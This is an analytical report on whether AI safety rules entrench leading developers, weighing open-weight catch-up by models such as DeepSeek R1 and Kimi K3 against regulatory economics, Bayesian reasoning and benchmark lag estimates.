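# Open-Weight Catch-Up and the Worry That AI Safety Rules Entrench Incumbents

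## The entrenchment worry and the argument from catch-up

The entrenchment worry is that laws meant to make artificial intelligence safer will give the companies that already lead the field a lasting advantage that rivals cannot compete away. A common reply is that rivals are catching up, which would be unlikely if the leaders were really protected. Since January 2025, several developers, the best known of them Chinese, have released models only months behind the best American ones.

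The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time. Leaders are the developers of those models, in 2026 chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Followers are developers that reach a level of capability after a leader has demonstrated it. Leaders mostly sell closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which customers can reach only through the owner's products or a paid interface. The followers that started this debate release open-weight models instead. Kristian Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes these as models whose numerical parameters, which encode what the model learned, others can download, modify and run. The training data and methods may stay private.

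### Safety rules

Four sorts of rule come up in the debate, some of them law and some only proposed:

- Testing. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" to evaluate those models and to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.
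- Reporting. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as the security researcher Niels Provos (2026) notes in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*.
- Audits. Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings. OpenAI endorsed a version without that duty, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).
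- Approval before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation built on five principles, among them testing and auditing. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Testing and approval are easy to confuse because both happen before a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examined a framework that separates them. Developers would have to submit a model to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, but CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Such a rule means expense and a limited delay for developers, while an approval rule gives somebody the power to block a release. Anthropic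 wants an approval rule, and so does Third Way, a Washington think tank that builds no models. Its *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting, with any decision to block a release limited in time and reversible.

### The worry at its strongest

Part of the worry is that outside evaluators, a safety team and a legal department cost much the same whether a developer earns $100 million a year or $50 billion. If compliance cost, say, $20 million a year, it would take up 20% of the smaller firm's revenue and 0.04% of the larger one's. The newsletter A Moveable Feed reports this as a standard complaint on the American right, where critics expect the overhead of reporting, disclosure and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) to fall hardest on small firms and open-source projects.

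Approval powers raise a further problem because even a well-funded rival has to wait for permission. Provos combines the concerns about expense and permission. He points out that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators, lobbyists and the published test reports that accompany its models. If the law makes these a condition of release, Anthropic's competitors will have to pay for them too before they can enter the market. He is criticizing the Advanced AI Framework, a proposal Anthropic published in 2026. It would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training) and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would face outside evaluation and recurring reporting requirements. Courts could fine them, pause their future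 releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on the market.

Provos thinks a threshold like that makes matters worse for small firms, even though it exempts them. A startup can experiment freely below the line, but it becomes subject to the rules just when it becomes a credible threat to the leaders. The spending test can also cover a laboratory that has no revenue. Anthropic proposes to replace the compute threshold with a test of capability as training gets cheaper, so Provos expects the rules' coverage to grow. He has a point about who gets the exemption. Still, a laboratory that spends a billion dollars a year can probably afford an evaluator, so the complaint about fixed costs is much weaker above the threshold. The remaining concerns are delay and the discretion of whoever grants permission.

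People with quite different politics share this worry. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they regulate. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, sees the EU's AI Act as a better way to set standards, but he also told Tom's Hardware that the companies should not be allowed to "form a safety cartel". In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's fears about cyberattacks credible but added that restricting access may favour large AI companies. A Lawfare writer who disputes that regulation holds America back grants that heavy-handed rules can "entrench incumbents".

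Provos's case has a gap, though. He argues that a release gate would burden lawful American companies while open-weight models from abroad spread beyond its reach, and that the financial threshold may spare GLM and Kimi, the models of the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI. If so, the gate would protect the leaders from American challengers but handicap them against Chinese ones. It would entrench them against both only if the government also restricted the distribution, hosting or commercial use of foreign weights inside the United States. Provos expects a capability threshold to push policy toward such restrictions.

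### Two releases: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company with roots in a hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training process that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. DeepSeek gave the weights away under a licence that allows commercial use. David Kirichenko, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reported that the release caused shares in the chipmaker Nvidia to fall by more than 17%, wiping out over $600 billion of market value. Much of the shock came from a reported training cost of under $6 million, though several chip analysts disputed that DeepSeek had matched the advanced American systems so cheaply.

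The other release came eighteen months later, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It published the weights on 27 July, according to WAM's *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). Within a day of the announcement, K3 displaced Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to top a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (the part of a program that users see), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). AI-related shares fell again. Moonshot AI concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3's overall performance still trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Stout thinks the gap may now be a matter of quarters rather than years.

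Two events complicate the K3 story. A month before the launch, US export controls had briefly held back a leading developer by forcing Anthropic to take Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline. On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable, that is, by training it on Fable's outputs.

### The argument in premises

People who cite these releases usually leave the argument unstated. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

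1. If the leaders had a durable moat, followers would not have come close to them.
2. Followers have come close to them.
3. Therefore the leaders have no durable moat.

The logic is valid, so any weakness must lie in the premises or in the meaning of the words. "Moat" can mean a barrier that keeps rivals from matching a firm's product or one that keeps them from taking its customers. A follower with an equally good model may still lack the distribution, computing capacity or customer trust it needs to earn money from that model. Economists call these complementary assets. R1 and K3 are evidence against the first kind of barrier. On the second, von Thun does say of the leaders that "they don't have huge moats, even if they've acquired a lot of users", but that is a judgement about the market, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

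Another weakness of the first premise is that a small gap may only reflect how much easier it is to follow than to lead. Kirichenko estimates that second movers can replicate and refine a pioneer's advances at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. The figures are rough, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would let a follower stay a few months behind for years without ever taking the lead. If Kratsios is right about K3, the follower in that case even needed the leader's model to learn from.

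In the second premise, "close" depends on the test, as the contrast between the coding leaderboard and Moonshot's own admission shows. "Durable" is also hard to judge. Two releases eighteen months apart show that the leaders' head start has been short so far, but they are weak evidence about a barrier that somebody might build next year.

### The 2025 dispute was about monopoly

Safety rules had little to do with the argument at first. Before R1, many economists and regulators expected a handful of firms to dominate AI because it costs so much to build. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Breaking the Moat* sets out the reasoning. Training a leading model requires an enormous fixed investment, and such costs, together with network effects (a product becomes more useful as more people use it), push a market towards natural monopoly, where a few firms can serve everyone more cheaply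 than many could. Competition agencies had jointly warned that AI could entrench "market power". *DeepSeek Shows Why Regulators May Be Getting AI Wrong*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of much antitrust enforcement, presented that warning as a mistake.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, under President Biden, drew the opposite lesson in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025). She wrote that American technology giants had cash, computing power, data and a government ban on selling advanced chips to China, yet the Chinese firm DeepSeek had seemingly challenged them "on the cheap". She argued that this happened because the giants had spent years protecting their dominance by buying rivals and building anticompetitive moats. She called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine", a warning of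 what happens to an industry without enough competition.

Brian Albrecht, ICLE's chief economist, answered Khan in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. If the supposed monopolies were as unassailable as she suggested, he argued, "DeepSeek's success wouldn't be possible". This is the original form of the argument from catch-up, and it concerns monopoly power in general, across chips, data and capital. Mark Jamison (2025), in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, similarly argued that a competitor had just overcome barriers the Biden administration thought insurmountable. Drop Site News took the opposite view in an article headlined *DeepSeek just proved Lina Khan right*.

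Albrecht and Khan were partly addressing different questions. Khan complained that American incumbents buy up or shut out American upstarts, which weakens the whole industry against foreign competitors. A challenger from Hangzhou refutes the idea that the incumbents are unassailable, but it barely affects her complaint about the home market. Albrecht conceded that DeepSeek itself might never threaten the leaders, but argued that threats rarely come from where incumbents expect them. The debate has since turned to whether a moat would be bad. In a law review article, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a little market power in AI might be good, because the prospect of profit pays for innovation.

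Khan's essay listed a weakening of "sensible efforts to require adequate testing" among the favours that the giants might ask of the government. Her view that looser testing would help the incumbents is surprising in light of the later debate. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, took a similar line in *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025), an essay republished by Brookings. He thought DeepSeek had shown that competition works, and he wanted antitrust enforcement together with safety audits at least as strict as those in finance. Zeynep Tufekci came closer to the subject of this report in *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, where she wrote that DeepSeek had exposed America's approach to AI safety and regulation as "largely nonsense". She was criticising the reasoning behind the policy, which is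 a separate question from whether the policy also favoured the leaders.

### From monopoly to safety rules

The argument needs one more step to reach a conclusion about safety rules. It must add that if safety rules had entrenched the leaders, the leaders would have a durable moat, and that because they have none, the rules have not entrenched them. But that conclusion would also be true if no safety rule had yet applied to anybody. When DeepSeek got around the barriers in the 2025 dispute, frontier training was expensive and the chip controls were in force, so R1's success tested those barriers to some extent. A model's success tests a safety rule in the same way only if the rule was in force at the time, covered the developer and was enforceable against it. A law that took effect after a model's release cannot have slowed that model, and an American law may never have covered a Chinese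 developer. Chinese developers do have their own regulator, and Collin Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add little to its existing rules to control a truly dangerous model.

So everything depends on which claim about safety rules catch-up is supposed to refute. There are three, and people on both sides slide between them:

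- Existing safety rules have already entrenched the leaders.
- Existing safety rules will entrench the leaders once they bind.
- Stricter rules, so far only proposed, would entrench the leaders.

Open-weight catch-up counts most directly against the claim that safety rules have already entrenched incumbents. The evidence is incomplete, because benchmarks don't include developers that gave up under compliance burdens, and nobody can observe how close the followers would have come without the rules. But few critics claim that entrenchment has already happened. It would be an odd claim to make about American rules, since Axios reported in July 2026 that the United States still had no detailed safety standards for its models.

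A Moveable Feed complains that overhead "will fall hardest" on small firms. This is a forecast about what happens when rules take effect, so pointing to R1 and K3 can hardly refute it. Testing it requires the text of the laws, their thresholds, and an estimate of what compliance costs a firm that has just crossed one.

Sacks, Provos and Mishcon de Reya are mostly concerned with what rules that do not exist yet could do. Catch-up may even strengthen their worry, because the closer the followers come, the more the leaders stand to gain from a rule that keeps them out. Stout, who welcomes cheap open-weight models as ordinary competition, argues that a ban on them would hand a small group of American firms "a legally protected moat". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the leaders' calls for a slower pace came at a "very suspicious"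 time, just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. This is evidence of a mixed motive, since both she and von Thun accept that the safety fears are real. It does not settle the effect of any particular rule, because a rule proposed out of self-interest may cost rivals little to obey, while a sincere one may ruin them.

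## Economic theory: when a safety rule shuts out rivals

The suspicion that rules entrench incumbents is much older than AI. One line of economic theory explains why an industry would want regulation. Another, called raising rivals' costs, explains how a firm can profit from a rule it must also obey. Together they suggest what must be true for a safety rule to shut out rivals, and therefore what a successful follower can disprove.

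### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated the government's power to compel people to act, which no company has, as a resource that industries try to use. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He accepted that some measures, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, hurt the industries they cover, but thought these were exceptions.

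Stigler asked why the American oil industry wanted import quotas rather than cash. The quotas added $5 billion or more a year to the price of petroleum products, and half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well. His answer was that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. An established firm can therefore gain more from a barrier to entry than from a subsidy that any firm may claim.

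Besides subsidies, Stigler thought industries seek control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitutes, and government price-fixing. As an example of entry control, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which decides whether a new bank gets deposit insurance, had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate certificates while the number of licensed carriers fell. Regulators could also slow firms that had already entered. A new savings and loan company, for example, could not attract deposits by paying more than the going local rate. Provos's complaint about thresholds that catch a startup just as it becomes a threat is similar.

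Of the four kinds of AI safety rule, approval before release is the most like these certificates. An important difference is that the aviation board could refuse every newcomer, however competent, while a safety test can in principle pass everyone who meets its standard. People who worry that approval would entrench incumbents mostly doubt that the test would work that way in practice.

Stigler's longest example was state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000-pound loads on trucks that served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (trucks competed less on long hauls)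 and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits. Road quality is a legitimate public reason for a limit, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. The same rule could therefore protect both the roads and the railways, and the sincerity of the road engineers would not show how much it protected the railways.

The truckers' allies mattered too. Farmers with trucks wanted loose limits, and businesses that build on open-weight models are in a similar position. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations publicly defended open weights as good for competition.

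Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern. Some kinds of entry are also very hard to control. Stigler's examples were domestic servants and private car-pooling, which bus companies could not stop. The use of a model that anyone can download looks similarly hard to restrict.

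Stigler's theory predicts who will ask for a rule better than it predicts what the rule will do. Even ProMarket (2021), in a series marking the fiftieth anniversary of his article, credited him above all with asking the right questions.

### Raising rivals' costs

Twelve years later, Salop and Scheffman (1983) described the mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, which compared two ways of harming a competitor. In predatory pricing, a firm sells cheaply, often at a loss, until its rivals give up, and hopes to recover the money afterwards. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, because those rivals sell less and prices rise. It doesn't need large cash reserves, and its rivals don't have to leave the market.

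Firms can shut out rivals without help from the government. *Exclusion and Antitrust* retells the classic example of Alcoa, an aluminium producer that allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its rivals. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies the idea to AI. A company that sells both access to its model and applications built on it may give competing applications slower service, steer users towards its own, or keep its best model for chosen partners. Besanson added the last possibility after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on restricted terms in April 2026. His economic model contains no government safety rule, so a leader's advantage is not in itself evidence that a law produced it.

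A government rule can have the same effect as Alcoa's contracts. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price, many small firms each produce the quantity that is most profitable at that price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can sell its old quantity at a higher price. It profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

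The size of the price rise follows from their set-up with a little algebra:

Price rise = (rise in the small firms' marginal cost) ÷ (1 + D ÷ ((1 − M) × S))

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and M is the dominant firm's market share. D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and S is the percentage by which small firms raise output in response to the same price rise. With invented values of M = 0.6, D = 1 and S = 2, the divisor is 2.25, so a rule that adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by about 44 cents. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 44 cents to its own average cost. If buyers can easily go elsewhere and D is 10, the price rises by only about 7 cents. With perfectly elastic demand, where any price rise drives every buyer away, the dominant firm gains nothing.

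Most AI safety duties impose fixed costs, such as the cost of an annual audit. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost does not change what it costs a developer to serve its next customer, so a follower that pays for the audit and stays in business has no reason to raise its price. The leaders gain only if the audit drives some followers out or keeps others from starting. Salop and Scheffman allowed for this, noting that if average costs rise enough, some small firms leave and others never enter. Whether testing, reporting and audits help the leaders therefore depends on the size of the bill. The cost of monitoring every user's activity, by contrast, would grow with the number of users.

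Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed a test that applies to both kinds of cost. Judges would ask whether the conduct puts rivals at a cost disadvantage large enough to let the accused firm raise its price.

### Four conditions for entrenchment

Applied to a safety rule, these theories yield four conditions:

1. The rule binds the rival. It is in force, it covers the rival, and somebody can enforce it.
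2. It costs the rival more in proportion to its size than it costs the leader.
3. That cost is large beside the other costs of entering the market.
4. The rival cannot serve the market from outside the rule.

The first condition is close to common sense, though a rule can have some effect before it binds. A startup that expects to cross a threshold in two years may have trouble raising money today. But investors would hold back only if they expected the rule to be very costly, so the other conditions still have to hold.

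A rule can raise smaller firms' costs more than their larger rivals' even if it treats every firm the same. Salop and Scheffman cite a case in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for the dominant firms, which relied on machinery. They also show that a rule that burdens every firm equally can sometimes raise the whole industry's profits, if entry barriers already protect it and demand is not very sensitive to price. Customers would lose in that case, but the smaller firms might gain along with the leaders.

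The third condition follows from the fixed-cost argument and from Krattenmaker and Salop's test. The fourth comes from Stigler's car-pooling example. It also explains why the price formula gives a weak effect when elasticity is high, since buyers who can turn to an uncovered supplier will not pay the dominant firm more. The gap in Provos's case is that it does not meet this fourth condition, because a leader that raised its prices would lose customers to the Chinese models that the release gate may not reach.

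Under an approval rule, a refusal satisfies the second and third conditions at once, because the rival cannot buy its way past it. A delay may or may not satisfy them. If a follower expects its new model to earn $100 million a year, a three-month wait would postpone about $25 million of revenue. A leader that waits as long for its next model keeps selling its current one, so the delay hurts it less. But the gap narrows if the follower also has an older model on sale or its customers are willing to wait.

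### A worked example

All the figures below are invented, since compliance costs and legal thresholds depend on actual laws. The rule requires every developer above a threshold to spend $20 million a year on compliance, the same amount as in the earlier comparison. Each of the three firms also pays $1 billion a year for computing.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | Yearly duty | Duty as share of revenue | Duty as share of computing bill |
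|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% | 2% |
| Covered follower | $100 million | $20 million | 20% | 2% |
| Exempt follower | $40 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |

The duty weighs 500 times as heavily on the covered follower as on the leader, so the second condition clearly holds. But the follower could not pay for $1 billion of computing out of $100 million of revenue. It depends on investors, who had to cover a gap of $900 million before the rule and must cover $920 million after it. The duty changes the decision to enter only if the follower's expected return lies between $1 billion and $1.02 billion. That range is narrow, so the third condition fails for this firm.

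The exempt follower pays nothing, so even the first condition fails. But its costs jump when it grows past the exemption threshold. If it keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, it needs another $100 million of revenue to cover the $20 million duty. Some firms might prefer to stay small, which is the slower growth Stigler described. A duty that rose gradually with size would avoid most of the problem.

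The comforting result assumes a billion-dollar computing bill, but a firm catching up with the pioneer may pay far less. Kirichenko's higher estimate puts a follower's computing bill at a tenth of the pioneer's, or $100 million, so the $20 million duty adds 20% to it. His lower estimate is a hundredth, or $10 million, which makes the duty twice as large as the computing bill. The cheaper it becomes to follow, the more a fixed duty can exclude followers, if the rule covers them. A threshold based on training compute would tend to exempt them, though one based on a model's capabilities might not.

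This result weakens the argument that cheap followers prove safety rules are harmless. Cheap followers show that the old barriers were lower than people thought, which also means that a flat fee, once it applies, would be a larger part of whatever barrier is left.

### How far catch-up should move a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. It uses the probability given to the claim before seeing the evidence (the prior) and the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

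Take the claim that existing safety rules have already entrenched the leaders, and start undecided, at 50%. Suppose that, if the claim were true, followers would come within months of the frontier with probability 0.3, and that, if it were false, they would do so with probability 0.9. These numbers are again invented. After seeing catch-up, the probability of the claim is:

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%

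Catch-up therefore halves the belief here but does not eliminate it, because followers might come close despite entrenchment. For instance, the leaders could be losing their technical advantage but keeping their customers. Someone who thinks this fairly likely might put the first probability at 0.6 and end up with a belief of 40%.

R1 and K3 also count as less than two full pieces of evidence. If they were independent, the second would lower the belief from 25% to 10%. But both came from Chinese developers that could study the leaders' published work and products, so much of what made the first release likely also made the second likely. The second should therefore move the belief by less than the first did.

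Now take a claim about a rule that has bound no follower, such as "this law will entrench the leaders once regulators enforce it". The probability of catch-up is the same whether the claim is true or false, say 0.9, and the calculation gives:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 50%

The belief stays at 50%. Any prior would stay unchanged as long as the two probabilities were equal, so even ten more releases like K3 would not change the result.

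The details of a release can bear on the conditions even when catch-up alone doesn't. If a follower needed very little money, a flat duty would weigh more heavily on it, which makes future entrenchment somewhat more likely. If its weights came from a country that the rule doesn't reach, and customers can still run them, entrenchment becomes less likely. Such details could reasonably change someone's mind about a proposed rule after K3, in either direction, but a high score on a coding leaderboard would be a poor reason to change it.

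The calculation also suggests that better evidence would be something much more likely with entrenchment than without it. Followers covered by a rule falling behind while similar uncovered followers kept pace would be one example, and a developer abandoning a model when it reached a threshold would be another. Equal progress in both groups, after the rule had been in force for some time, would be strong evidence against entrenchment.

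### What two formal models assume

Economists have begun to model competition among AI developers. Two recent papers cover market entry and open weights, but neither includes a safety rule that some followers escape.

Xu and colleagues study an incumbent developer, a business that adapts the incumbent's model for its own users, and an entrant that offers a competing model in the second of two periods. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. Openness makes its model easier to adapt, but some of what it publishes also helps the business adapt the entrant's model later. However, the business gains experience by using the incumbent's model, and in the basic version of the theory that experience doesn't help with any other model.

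A business customer stays with the incumbent if k × Q ≥ N, where Q is how much the customer used the incumbent's model in the first period, k is how much the customer learned from each unit of use, and N is how open the incumbent was. If Q = 4 and k = 0.1 (invented values), the incumbent keeps the customer as long as N is no higher than 0.4. When learning is weak, the incumbent opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer go. With stronger learning, it restricts openness to keep the customer, and with stronger learning still, it cuts its fee and becomes more open again.

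Xu and colleagues take catch-up for granted by setting aside differences in raw capability and, in their main analysis, assuming that the entrant's model is available. The incumbent can still keep the customer because of the customer's own experience, even without regulation. This supports the distinction between matching a leader's model and taking its business. In an extension where entry costs money and the incumbent commits to its prices first, the incumbent can sometimes keep the entrant out altogether.

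The rule they do examine requires full openness, which in their main setting makes it impossible for the incumbent to retain the customer. The rule can still do harm, because an incumbent that would otherwise have charged little, in order to build a lasting relationship, now charges the high fee while it can. If the harm in the first period exceeds the later benefit of easier switching, total welfare falls, which they call an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models. An openness mandate also differs from a duty to test or audit. The model leaves out the mandate's compliance costs, and they say that a full evaluation would have to add these along with any safety benefits.

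*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety rules in a market where one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the firms money. Both the firms and the provider can reduce the risk by paying for more safety training. The paper covers everyday errors like this one and leaves out catastrophic risks.

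He considers a rule that sets a minimum level of safety for the firms' finished products and an audit that requires a minimum level from the provider itself. Neither reduces investment in safety. If the minimum is too strict, however, the firms may stop using the model, and the provider may leave the market. The rule would then drive out the established company, which is nearly the reverse of the entrenchment worry. But his provider has no regulated rivals, and he assumes perfect enforcement, so his analysis cannot show whether the rule would hurt a follower more.

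Tsoy considers entry and open weights only in an appendix, separately from the rules. In that analysis, a customer could fall back on a possible entrant or a free open-weight model. This alternative lowers the fees the provider can charge but doesn't change its safety investment. If an entrant promises equal safety training and customers pay by subscription, the provider makes a profit only if its number of customers multiplied by its bargaining power (a number between 0 and 1) is greater than one. With bargaining power of 0.5, it needs more than two customers. This is because the provider spreads its safety spending over all its customers, while a single customer that switched would have to cover the entrant's entire safety spending. Safety spending can therefore favour the developer with more customers even without a law.

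Tsoy also mentions earlier work by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in which a company can enter the market only if its model is safe enough compared with the others. This is closer to a release gate, though the entrant still cannot bypass it.

Combining the two halves of Tsoy's analysis suggests that the same safety standard could hurt or help the leading provider, depending on whether the law covers the company that makes the model or the business that uses it. If an audit applies to the provider but not to the open-weight alternative, the provider bears the cost of the audit while earning lower fees, so a strict minimum would drive it out sooner than if no alternative existed. If the rule instead applies to finished products, a firm that uses the open-weight model must do all the required safety training itself, whereas the provider's customers get part of it with the model they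 buy. Tsoy's equations imply that such a rule preserves or increases the provider's advantage over the open-weight model, provided its own safety spending stays the same.

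## Benchmark evidence: how far followers are behind

The catch-up argument depends on followers having come close to the leaders. Researchers measure the gap with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models and scored the same way. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers calculate the lag and which tests they choose.

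### How to calculate a lag

The basic measure of a follower's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that combines several hard benchmarks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2. The 3.4-month lag doesn't predict when a follower will reach 60.

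The calculation covers only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324 in the data, that beat every earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek V3 had the longest lag, arriving in December 2024, 9.8 months after Claude 3 Opus. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest, arriving in April 2026, 2.2 months after Claude Sonnet 4.6. The index uses tests that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 bunch together near the bottom and their order is unreliable.

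Measuring only on release days makes followers look closer than they usually are. An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. For example, in the May 2026 data of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's own index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, scored about 153.5. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when Moonshot released it on 20 April, and more than six months behind by 28 May.

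### Epoch AI's three estimates

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's ability, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch has used it three times to estimate how far followers are behind leaders. Each 90% interval in the table probably contains the true average.

| Estimate | Period | When a follower counts as caught up | Average lag | Average score gap |
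|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025: open-weight against closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | The difference in scores is not statistically significant | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), with a headline figure of 3 | 7 points (90% interval 0 to 14) |
| Epoch AI: Chinese against American | 2023 to late 2025 | The scores are within 1 point | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Not given |
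| Epoch AI, May 2026: open-weight against closed | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | The follower wins in at least 5% of resampled datasets | 4 months | 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |

For the May estimate, Epoch drew from its benchmark scores at random, with repeats, to make many slightly different datasets, and recalculated the index for each one. If an open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the datasets, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. Under this lenient test, the average lag was four months. It rose to six when Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

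Epoch described the four-month lag as slightly larger than the one it had found in October, but this is weak evidence that the leaders were pulling away, because four months is well inside the October interval and the methods differ. In October, Epoch measured the lag at each score level that both closed and open-weight models had reached. This excluded levels that no open-weight model had reached yet, some of which might turn out to have the longest lags. In May, Epoch measured, for each day, how far back it had to go to find a closed frontier that the best open-weight model could match. That method includes every day, however far behind the followers were.

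Epoch's result also leaves out some models, because Epoch can score a model only if enough benchmark results exist for it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the shortest lag on the Artificial Analysis index, had no ECI score in May, so Epoch may have missed some catch-up. But Epoch notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, which would hide part of their lead.

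The Chinese developers' seven-month average lag is longer than the open-weight lag partly because Epoch used a stricter standard for a match. American companies also released some of the strongest early open-weight models, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. In Epoch's May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 to 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Epoch had earlier reported that no Chinese model had surpassed o3.

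### The one-year lag of 2024

In 2024, open-weight models were about a year behind. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it also took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

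The two tests give different results for how close that Llama model was to the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024. On Epoch's index it was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model, which was only a month old. On WeirdML it had just caught up with GPT-4, which was already well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on the test, someone could have claimed that open-weight models had caught up completely or that they were a generation behind.

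WeirdML also shows why it matters to count advances that open-weight models have not yet matched. OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced step-by-step reasoning in September 2024, pushed the closed frontier far ahead. DeepSeek R1 was the first capable open-weight reasoning model, but neither it nor its May 2025 update reached o1's level on WeirdML. Several other Chinese models roughly caught up with DeepSeek but did not pass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, open-weight models still hadn't matched its advance. The post's conclusion that the gap was not shrinking was tentative because it rested on few releases.

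### Why months and points don't convert

The leaders improve unevenly, so the same score gap can mean different time lags. If the frontier rose by a steady two points a month, an 8-point gap would always be a four-month lag.

Suppose a closed model reaches 50 points on a benchmark in March and a follower reaches 50 in June. The follower's lag is three months, but the score gap depends on what the leaders have released since. If their best model now scores 52, the gap is 2 points, and if it scores 70, the gap is 20. If neither side then releases anything for six months, the gap stays the same while the lag grows by six months.

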